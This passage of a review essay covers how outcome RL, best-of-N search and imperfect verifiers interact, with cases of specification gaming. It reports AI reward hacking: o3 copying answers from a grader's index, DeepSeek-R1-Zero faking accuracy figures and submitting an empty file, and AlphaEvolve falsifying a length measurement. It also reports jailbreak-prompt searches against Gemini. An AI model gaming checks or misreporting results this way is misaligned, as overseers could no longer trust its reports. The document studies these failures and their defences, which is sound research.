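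In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided each improvement into three parts: finishing more often within the length limit, being right more often when they finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only 3.5% held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails eight times in a row about two times in three. Because so few problems met even this loose standard, the results support Yue and colleagues.

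*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training can lower or raise a model's success rate over many attempts. The researchers trained two models on mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. In most cases, the trained model did better than the base model on one attempt and worse on 1,024. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model seldom solved, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt, and from 34% to 51% on 1,024.

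Another comparison covered the methods that one of the models used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions at each stage. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search.

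This is good evidence that training changes which methods a model uses, but not that the base model was incapable of using those methods. A method that the base model uses 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing methods is enough to explain both the gains and the losses. The model solves more problems within a fixed number of attempts if training makes a rare but valid method more common, and fewer if training suppresses it.

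Yue and colleagues are therefore probably right about what short training with right-or-wrong rewards usually does, but "bounded by the base model" is too strong as a general rule. Very little is strictly outside a language model's range, so the important thing in practice is how much training changes p. If training raises a method's probability from one in a million to one in 100, the base model could already produce it, but few people would have sampled enough to find it. Most of these tests also used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

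Help during training can make a larger difference. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested a small model on 90 competition problems, with up to 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 52 of them, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 54. Reinforcement learning with a teacher's guidance on problems the model could not yet solve raised it to 63. The guidance let the model earn rewards on problems from which it would otherwise have learned nothing, but it also added outside knowledge, so the nine extra problems don't measure what selection can achieve alone.

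## How the quality of the selector decides what search returns

In the program-writing example, the generator writes a sound program once in 10,000 draws and the verifier accepts 90% of them, so nine draws in 100,000 are both sound and accepted. Loophole programs are ten times as common and half of them pass, which adds another 50 accepted programs per 100,000 draws. Nine of every 59 accepted programs are therefore sound, or about 15%. Increasing the sampling budget N from a thousand draws to a million produces more accepted programs, but the sound share is still about 15%.

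If the verifier accepted only 1% of loophole programs instead of 50%, the share of accepted programs that are sound would rise from 15% to 90%. If it instead accepted every sound program rather than 90% of them, that share would rise only from 15% to 17%.

Rarer solutions need a better verifier, as in Avestimehr and colleagues' loop. The verifier in the example can accept at most 9% of loophole programs if at least half of the programs it accepts are to be sound. If sound programs appeared once in a million draws, the limit would be 0.09%.

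### The success formula for an imperfect verifier

Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that draws N candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. Let *a* be the probability that a single draw is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. Then

chance of returning a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

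The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. They can be multiplied because the draws are independent, so the number of accepted candidates doesn't affect how likely each one is to be correct.

The table applies the formula to the example, with three verifiers that all accept 90% of sound programs but differ in how many loophole programs they accept.

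| N | Coverage | Success if no loopholes pass | Success if 1% pass | Success if 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.87% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 59% | 57% | 15% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% | 90% | 15% |

With 100 draws, the three verifiers perform almost equally well. A false acceptance can lose the system a correct answer only if the same round also contains an accepted sound program, which is rare in a small round. With 10,000 draws, nearly every round contains accepted loophole programs, and success with the weakest verifier has reached its ceiling of a/s. Anyone who compared the verifiers at N = 100 would therefore see little reason to use a better one.

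The same gap appears in real data. When sampled repeatedly on 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of them, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

A verifier's false-positive rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that fixed tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right. Developers who replace the generator but keep the tests should therefore measure the false-positive rate again.

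### When the highest score wins

Many systems return the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. Suppose the score in the example ranks every loophole program above every sound one, and every sound one above the failures. The search then returns a sound program only if the round contains at least one and no loophole programs. The chance of this is 0.9% with 100 draws, peaks at about 3.5% with 950, and falls to 0.003% by 10,000. Coverage keeps rising with more draws, but a large round almost always contains a loophole program, which outranks any sound one.

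Iyengar shows that, when a system picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, its success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates as N grows. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates. On a mathematics benchmark, picking the top candidate by a score that combined many judges and reward models gave the right answer to 86–93% of the problems, compared with about 81% when language-model judges made the selection. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to one judge.

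### Coverage without recognition

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) measured coverage and selection separately on 441 hard geometry problems. A small language model trained for the task wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem. A second model estimated how likely each solution was to be right, and the system used these estimates as weights in a vote on the final answer. Going from 8 to 16 solutions raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share of selected answers that were right only rose from 37.9% to 38.0%.

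The reason becomes clearer when the problems are grouped by how many of the 16 solutions reached the correct answer.

| Solutions with the correct answer | Weighted vote correct | Highest-scoring solution correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Two | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| Three or more | 75.6% | 67.7% |

A problem first solved in the second eight draws is one the model rarely solves, so it will usually have only one or two correct solutions. The selector handles these cases worst, partly because several similar mistakes can outweigh one correct solution in the vote. The second model's scores are also weak. When only one solution was correct, the second model ranked it above all the wrong ones about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a random ranking.

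Even the coverage figures may be too high, since they count any solution that ends in the right number. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning in one such solution for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged 12 solutions supported by the given facts and 181 faulty. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. About 12% of the faults concerned details of the figure that the written description left open, so GPT-5.4 may have been somewhat too strict. Still, checking only the final number seems to have a high false-positive rate as a test of whether a derivation is valid.

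More samples cannot make up for a selector that lacks the relevant information. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove this with a simple construction in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. In its smallest version, one of two answers, A or B, is right, and the generator produces each half the time, whichever is right. Ten samples then contain the right answer 99.9% of the time. But the samples look the same whether A or B is right, so a selector that sees nothing else must behave the same way in both cases. If it chooses A 60% of the time, it is correct 60% of the time when A is right but only 40% of the time when B is right. Any gain over chance in one case is a loss in the other, so no selection rule can beat chance in both, even with a million samples.

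In the general version, there are M possible answers and only one is wrong. Each draw is right with probability 1 − 1/M, which approaches 1 as M grows, but the selector still cannot identify the wrong answer. That information has to come from outside the draws, such as from running the program, checking the proof, or using a judge with knowledge of the task. Majority voting works without it only when the right answer is also the one the generator produces most often.

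Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is also sufficient for best-of-N, assuming that the selector scores candidates by the true measure of success.

For iterated search, even a perfect check on finished answers may not be enough. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle in which switches must be set so that a formula comes out true. Checking a complete setting is quick. But suppose the formula is true whenever the first switch is on, and otherwise depends on a hard puzzle about the remaining switches. Judging whether turning the first switch off is a good step then requires deciding whether the hard puzzle has a solution. A selector that scores intermediate steps may therefore need much more knowledge than one that checks only the final result.

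More encouragingly, the same paper shows that if a judge picks the better of two candidates with a probability even slightly above one half, a majority vote over enough repeated comparisons can be as reliable as one wants. At 60% accuracy, about 230 votes are enough to reduce the chance of error on one pair to 1%. The theorem requires errors to be independent across votes, but the errors of real judges often aren't independent.

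A good selector can capture most of the gain from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. The selector, a set of model calls that rejected some repairs and compared the rest in pairs, reached 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. In most of the remaining failures, none of the eight attempts was correct, so unlike the geometry system, this one would benefit more from a better generator than from a better selector.

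### Learned scores and over-optimisation

Where no test or proof checker exists, developers often train a *reward model*, which learns from examples to predict how good an answer is. Its predictions contain errors, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours answers whose scores are too high. The resulting problem is called *over-optimisation*, and the standard early reference on it is the 2022 preprint *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Gui, Shao and colleagues cite it in *Whether or Where?* (2026) for the finding that optimising against a learned score can raise the score while making the answers worse. More recent papers try to work out when this happens in best-of-N, and at what budget.

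Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a comparison between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. With two draws, the score matters only if one answer is right and the other wrong, so going from one draw to two helps if right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. With many draws, only the highest scores matter, so a wrong answer can be selected even if wrong answers have a lower average score, provided their scores are more spread out.

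If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and the wrong answers have the wider one, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

N = exp(d² / 2g²),

where *d* is the right answers' lead in average score and *g* is how much larger the wrong answers' standard deviation is. The result is extremely sensitive to g. If right answers lead by one point, the turning point comes at about 7 draws when g is 0.5, about 260 when g is 0.3, and about 270,000 when g is 0.2.

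Yano and colleagues applied several reward models to the 10,000 stored solutions per problem from Brown and colleagues' study. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers were often more widely spread. The researchers read this as a sign that over-optimisation is frequent. That may be too strong. If the difference in spread is small, the point where more samples start to reduce accuracy can lie far beyond any budget a developer would use. Their analysis also shows that, even when the selector eventually picks right answers, the failure rate under an imperfect score falls only as a power of the number of samples, whereas with a perfect selector it falls exponentially.

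### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Gui and colleagues analyse the case in which a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. Quality has an upper limit but the error may not, so an extremely high score can come from either good quality or a large positive error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose one candidate in ten is good, with quality 1, and the rest are bad, with quality 0. To score 6, a good candidate needs an error of 5 and a bad one needs an error of 6. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so nearly all candidates with that score are good. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, so that very large ones are not especially rare, the two errors are almost equally likely, and the score does little to distinguish good candidates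 from bad ones. The table shows the share of good candidates at each score for three kinds of error. The middle column uses the *Laplace* distribution, in which each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times rarer. In the heavy-tailed column, the likelihood of a large error falls with the cube of its size.

| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 27% |
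| 6 | 96% | 23% | 16% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 23% | 13% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 23% | 10% |

A larger N produces higher top scores, so a wider search moves down the table. Gui and colleagues prove that the three patterns hold generally under their assumptions. With bell-curve errors, best-of-N keeps improving towards the best possible quality. With Laplace errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the quality of a single random draw. In the heavy-tailed case, if any N does better than one draw, some finite N is best, and going beyond it makes the answers worse.

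Thin tails give only partial protection, because the result assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad candidates. If errors are largest for bad candidates, even bell-curve errors can make best-of-N worse than picking at random, as in the analysis by Yano and colleagues. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In one simulation that failed this way, the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

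Small tests can miss the problem altogether, so a score that works at one search budget may fail at a larger one. If a score is misleading only for the top 0.1% of candidates, the coverage formula gives about a 1% chance that ten draws include one of them and a 63% chance that 1,000 draws do. In simulations with up to 512 draws, results clearly peaked and then declined when the errors had the heaviest tails. With one slightly heavy-tailed distribution, results were still improving at 512 draws, although the theory implies that they must eventually decline.

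The evidence from real reward models is less alarming, at least for small searches. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. The answers a model scored in the top eighth were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one case, choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. We can't infer much from 32 answers about searches that generate thousands.

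*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds best-of-N safer in one respect than reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model. The risk is *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which the score rises without limit while true quality does not improve. For a broad class of scores that excludes those with the heaviest tails, the highest of N scores grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of N. This limits how inflated the winning score can become but does not guarantee that the winning answer is good.

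### Remedies and their costs

Giving the selector more information addresses the problem most directly. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept one set of candidate software repairs fixed and let the selector consult the code repository. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the possible gain that the selector captured rose from 24% to 40%, but its judgements were slower.

Adding more judge votes is easier but less dependable. On GPQA, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised Iyengar's success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. On the mathematics benchmark it made almost no difference, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. A third of all the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls increased the acceptance of wrong answers by about 5% and of right answers by about 3%. Extra votes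 lower the ceiling a/s whenever they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger percentage than that of right answers. They also cost money that could pay for more candidates, and using the maximum number of votes was never the best use of the budget.

A stricter threshold rejects more wrong candidates, but also more right ones. With one attempt per software task, discarding repairs that a judge rated below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system could not try again. With four or more attempts, Iyengar's planning method set a strict threshold.

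Retraining the selector can shift errors from one set of problems to another. Yue and Qu trained their geometry selector to rank groups of solutions, which improved accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of problems and reduced it by 9.2 on another. A larger selector, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, gained 4.2 points on the second set but needed more computation for every candidate.

Developers can also limit N, the number of candidates generated. Gui and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong to choose a cap for each reward model and task, then tested the caps on other questions. In the six bad combinations, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no marked answers. It sorts the scores into a high group and a low group, assumes that the answers in the high group are right, and stops when the low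 group, whose scores are more spread out, is about to start supplying the highest score. This saves computation and helps when over-optimisation occurs, but the assumption fails on problems where wrong answers score higher on average, which were about 11% of the cases they examined.

Capping the number of draws does not help find rare solutions. In the example where loophole programs score highest, the best budget is about 950 draws, but 91% of rounds of that size contain no sound program. Finding a sound program reliably takes tens of thousands of draws, and only a better selector makes a search of that size worthwhile.

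*Pessimistic selection* keeps the large budget but penalises candidates whose scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this as a defence against reward hacking. Its analysis also shows that caution may sacrifice little. If quality follows a bell curve, even a perfect selector can expect an answer at most 3.0 standard deviations above average from 100 draws, and at most 4.3 from 10,000. But scores tend to be least certain for answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, so a strong penalty would remove many good solutions that nobody had anticipated, along with many loophole solutions.

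## Unintended solutions that search systems have found

Researchers who evolved programs by random mutation ran into loopholes decades before anyone used a language model as a generator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. The mutations in these experiments were undirected, so finding the loopholes did not require a clever generator.

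### Two cases from digital evolution

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, that could jump. His selector scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during a test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well while standing still.

Krcah then changed the selector to measure how high the block that started nearest the ground rose. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump. His change had closed only the version of the loophole he had already seen. Karl Sims, who pioneered such creatures in 1994, had rewarded speed and got tall creatures that fell over.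 Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring it.

In the second case, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to rule out mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then, to his confusion, began to rise.

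Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. He made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, which helped but did not stop copying rates from rising. Some programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

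The test deleted mutants that looked fast, so the only fast mutants left were those that looked slow. Calling these programs deceptive is misleading because no part of the system represented the test or planned to beat it. In Krcah's case, growing taller is simpler than learning to jump, so random changes found it more easily. Lehman and colleagues think this difference in difficulty often explains why evolution finds the loophole first.

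### AlphaEvolve's exploits

Georgiev and colleagues encountered a loophole on the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with every copy of itself shifted by up to one unit. The selector estimated the overlaps by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimates were badly wrong. The resulting scores were above 0.411, a limit that mathematicians had already proved no function could exceed.

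Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals are simple sums. This restriction had worked well on several related problems. They also report exploits that occurred when the selector used answers from a cheap, unreliable language model.

A false score is easy to spot when it exceeds a proven upper limit, but most problems don't have one. In the search for an arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one, the selector could show only that the total overlap was almost zero, because of rounding errors. The researchers therefore used a separate mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. That argument played no part in the scoring, so the search could not exploit it.

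People outside the development team had similar trouble. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but this evaluator evidently got the length from the candidate's own list, so the program could falsify the measurement.

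Bäuerle and colleagues call such exploits "notoriously hard to foresee". The AlphaEvolve team had compiled the common patterns into a prompt for a *critique agent*, a language model that inspects each experiment before it starts. The agent caught many familiar loopholes, but others still often emerged during the search. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Participants usually responded by starting with short runs, looking at pictures of the results instead of reading programs of 1,000 or more lines, and restarting with a corrected evaluator.

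*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes two searches run with AlphaEvolve. The first looked for better designs for a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The second looked for a prompt that would disguise harmful requests, so that the team could test its defences.

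In the second search, the selector counted a missing response as a successful attack, so some early runs favoured extremely long prompts that crashed the servers. The team fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

The probe search had a different problem with noise. The same design can score better or worse depending on the random numbers used to start its training, so a search through about 2,500 designs also selects for luck. If all 2,500 were equally good and their scores varied independently along a bell curve, the best would still score about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by training each design several times, and recommend tracking measures that the search is not optimising. The winning probes improved on the starting design in the final tests, but by less than they had in the search.

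### Loopholes in rules written for people

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied loopholes in laws and contracts. They built 72 simulated rule systems and trained a language model by reinforcement learning to score well in them. Each round had four steps:

1. The model read the rules, the scoring system and a list of loopholes already closed, then wrote several plans in ordinary language.
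2. A second model translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, worked out the consequences and gave the plan a score.
3. Plans that scored well earned a reward, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Plans that used a closed loophole earned nothing.
4. The system turned each successful exploit into a new rule and added it to the list.

In one simulation, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved on an air fare and 50 points for arriving. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the model produced a plan that combined several tricks frequent flyers know well, such as buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the destination and getting off at the stopover.

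For 32 of the simulations, the researchers took real regulations that institutions had later amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. They counted how many of the removed amendments matched a loophole the model had found. The other 40 simulations contained invented loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds. The table compares reinforcement learning with three search methods that use the same number of attempts without retraining the model.

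| Method | Real regulations | Invented, realistic | Invented, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but best-of-N beat it by more than eight points in the fictional worlds. The untrained model still found more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations. Many had been in the news, so its pretraining data probably included reports of them. The study is good evidence that a model rewarded only for its score will propose known loopholes, but much weaker evidence that it can discover new ones.

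The best candidates for new loopholes are the 12.8% of distinct strategies for real regulations that matched none of the known amendments. But the lack of a match doesn't show that a strategy would work, and Liu and colleagues say these strategies need separate feasibility checks. The language model that did the matching agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs, although it sometimes gave broad strategies too much credit. For example, it counted the air-fare plan as a match for nine of ten amendments.

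Closing loopholes one at a time worked about as badly as it had for Krcah. In five simulations where training was extended from 10 rounds to 100, the best scores mostly levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones but avoided the wording of the new rules. Asking the model to criticise its own plans didn't help much either, since it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found.

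### Does reinforcement learning make exploits more common?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 language models took shortcuts in tasks that they could also complete honestly. The models worked with files and programming tools on jobs such as searching logs and speeding up code. A hidden check recomputed the correct answer. Separately, a set of rules searched the record of each model's actions for six kinds of exploit:

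- using answers left within reach
- altering the code that does the scoring
- faking the results of earlier steps
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads an answer
- fitting the answer to the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It came across the grader's index, which already listed them, and copied the answer in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. The answer was correct, so a selector that checked only the answer would have missed the shortcut. When the grader's files were out of reach, the model solved the task honestly. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a classifier. It read the submission checker, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the classifier. The submission passed the checker but failed the hidden test.

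The comparison most relevant to reinforcement learning is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. After that training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of its runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The table also shows results for harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

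| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The difference between V3 and R1-Zero is too large to be chance, but Thaman acknowledges that it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because anything else about the later training could also differ. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning to train the two Claude models, which used no exploits on the standard tasks. The most likely explanation is that exploits become common when reinforcement learning dominates the later training and little else discourages them. Thaman also reports rates for each type of task, some as low as 0.4%, but they are finer than the stated sample sizes seem to allow, so the overall gap deserves more weight than these rates.

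All 13 models used more exploits on the harder tasks, where a legitimate solution typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easier ones. For each model that started near zero, the increase could be chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be. It resembles the case of Krcah's creatures, where the loophole was easier to reach than the goal.

Thaman made the selector stricter by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and checking each step more closely. Across all the models, these changes cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The changes address kinds of exploit that the benchmark can detect, so they may do less against subtler ones.

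### Correct answers to the wrong question

A solution can also be unintended because the question was badly stated or ambiguous. Thomas Bloom's website catalogues more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent called Aletheia the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. Its verifier, a language model, judged 212 of the answers potentially correct, and human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of those.

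| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) addressed an unintended reading, often one that made the problem trivial. The most common cause was an ambiguous technical term. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. In other cases, the site had miscopied the problem or Erdős himself had misstated it. On problem 75, Aletheia correctly answered a nontrivial question, but outside experts then pointed out that the site had faithfully copied the problem from a paper in which Erdős misstated it. Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised wording for the flawed problems.

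An agent with no preference for easy readings could produce these results. Suppose it reads one problem in ten in an unintended way and solves 70% of those, because they are easy, but only 2% of the rest. Out of 700 problems, it would solve 49 under an unintended reading and about 13 as intended, which almost exactly matches the actual results. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how occasional misreadings can make up most of the accepted answers when answers are selected for correctness.

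A proof checker has the same weakness, because it checks only that a proof matches the formal statement it was given. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for the proof assistant Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Human reviewers check every contribution, yet the maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not express what their authors meant. About 83% of these errors came from mistranslating a clear, accurate statement. The rest came from unwritten conventions or mistakes in the original text.

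The maintainers use search to find such errors. They regularly run automated provers that try to prove or disprove the statements, then inspect the results, which mostly reveal faulty statements rather than new mathematics. A trivial proof of a famous conjecture, for instance, is a strong sign that someone left out a condition. A person still has to decide what the statement should have been before the maintainers correct it and run the provers again.

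### Old kinds of loophole in new places

Most of these exploits have close precedents in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, some twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator's numerical integration propelled them through the water. In a 1997 student contest of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making moves very far away on the board. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the enlarged board, crashed and forfeited.

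GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, found two more unintended solutions. When used to fix a sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the selector compared each program's output with files that held the correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the selector then gave perfect scores to that program and the others in its population.

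| Kind of loophole | Undirected mutation | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The selector approximates a calculation | Twitching swimmers | Irregular functions in AlphaEvolve |
| A crash counts as success | Five-in-a-row player | Overlong prompts in the Gemini tests |
| A trivial answer meets the literal requirement | GenProg's empty list | Trivial readings of Erdős problems |
| The candidate can affect the measurement | GenProg's deleted files | The redefined list length |

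The kind of loophole is the same in each row, but the particular flaw was new to the people who built the selector. Someone can know that integration errors are exploitable without knowing which function will exploit them.

Language models seem to have made some exploits easier for search systems to find. Creating a working new type of list that misreports its length takes several coordinated lines of code, which random changes would seldom produce. Copying an answer from an index requires recognising what the index is for. Language models can do both because they have learned how software works, knowledge that is equally useful for honest solutions.

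### How selective reporting distorts the record

The famous cases are weak evidence of how often loopholes occur. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that loopholes are varied and turn up in many kinds of search, but it cannot be used to estimate their rate because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as frequent but do not say how many of the 2,300 experiments it affected.

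Lehman and colleagues say that most exploits went unpublished because researchers saw them as annoying bugs and fixed them. People also tend to notice an exploit when its result is absurd, like an impossible score or a crashed server, so one that produces a believable score may go unnoticed. O3's copied answer would have gone unnoticed if Thaman had not logged which files the model read. The published cases probably make exploits look stranger and easier to catch than they are.

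Successes are subject to the same bias. Feng and colleagues object that people who say AI is accelerating mathematics often present only the cases where it worked, and leave out the hours experts spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier proofs. In their own project, the search for earlier proofs was the slowest step. It showed that nine of the 13 intended solutions already existed in the literature, leaving four that appeared to be new. Announcing only those four would have been accurate, but would have concealed 137 wrong answers and 50 correct answers to questions Erdős had not meant to ask.

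## The argument that new strategies cannot be foreseen

Researchers have known since the 1990s that search can exploit a scoring rule, yet particular exploits still surprise them. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that such surprises are unavoidable, because anyone who could fully foresee a new strategy would already have discovered it. This argument is partly right, but people often draw wider conclusions from it than it supports.

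### Popper's argument

Karl Popper used the idea against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

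The Jacobian conjecture fits this argument unusually well. A mathematician in 2025 could have bet that someone would refute the conjecture, but could not have written down a counterexample map without refuting it, because checking the map takes only a few lines of arithmetic. With a new drug, a chemist may list the right compound among a thousand others years before a trial shows that it works. Simonton's formulas concern knowing that an idea works, rather than naming it, since an idea whose value its creator already knows (v = 1) scores zero for creativity. Under these formulas, a forecaster could still name the compound in advance and give it a 50% chance of working.

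Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know and we do not, then we cannot know them now, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. Similarly, a teacher could tell a class that nobody can know the answers they don't know, but this doesn't show that the exam contains questions they can't answer. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference because, as the article concedes, people in the past repeatedly failed to anticipate later knowledge. More importantly for AI, the article also points out that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

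Popper also claimed a stricter proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Designers of AI systems instead want to predict what another system will find, which somebody may already know. AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered known solutions, and frequent flyers knew the air-fare tricks that Liu and colleagues' model proposed. Popper's argument applies to strategies that are new to the world, but many unanticipated strategies are new only to the designers, who could have foreseen them by reading more or asking the right person.

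### Agents that consider more options than their designers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed a related argument about AI in 2008 blog posts and later on Arbital, an explanatory website. The argument depends on three concepts.

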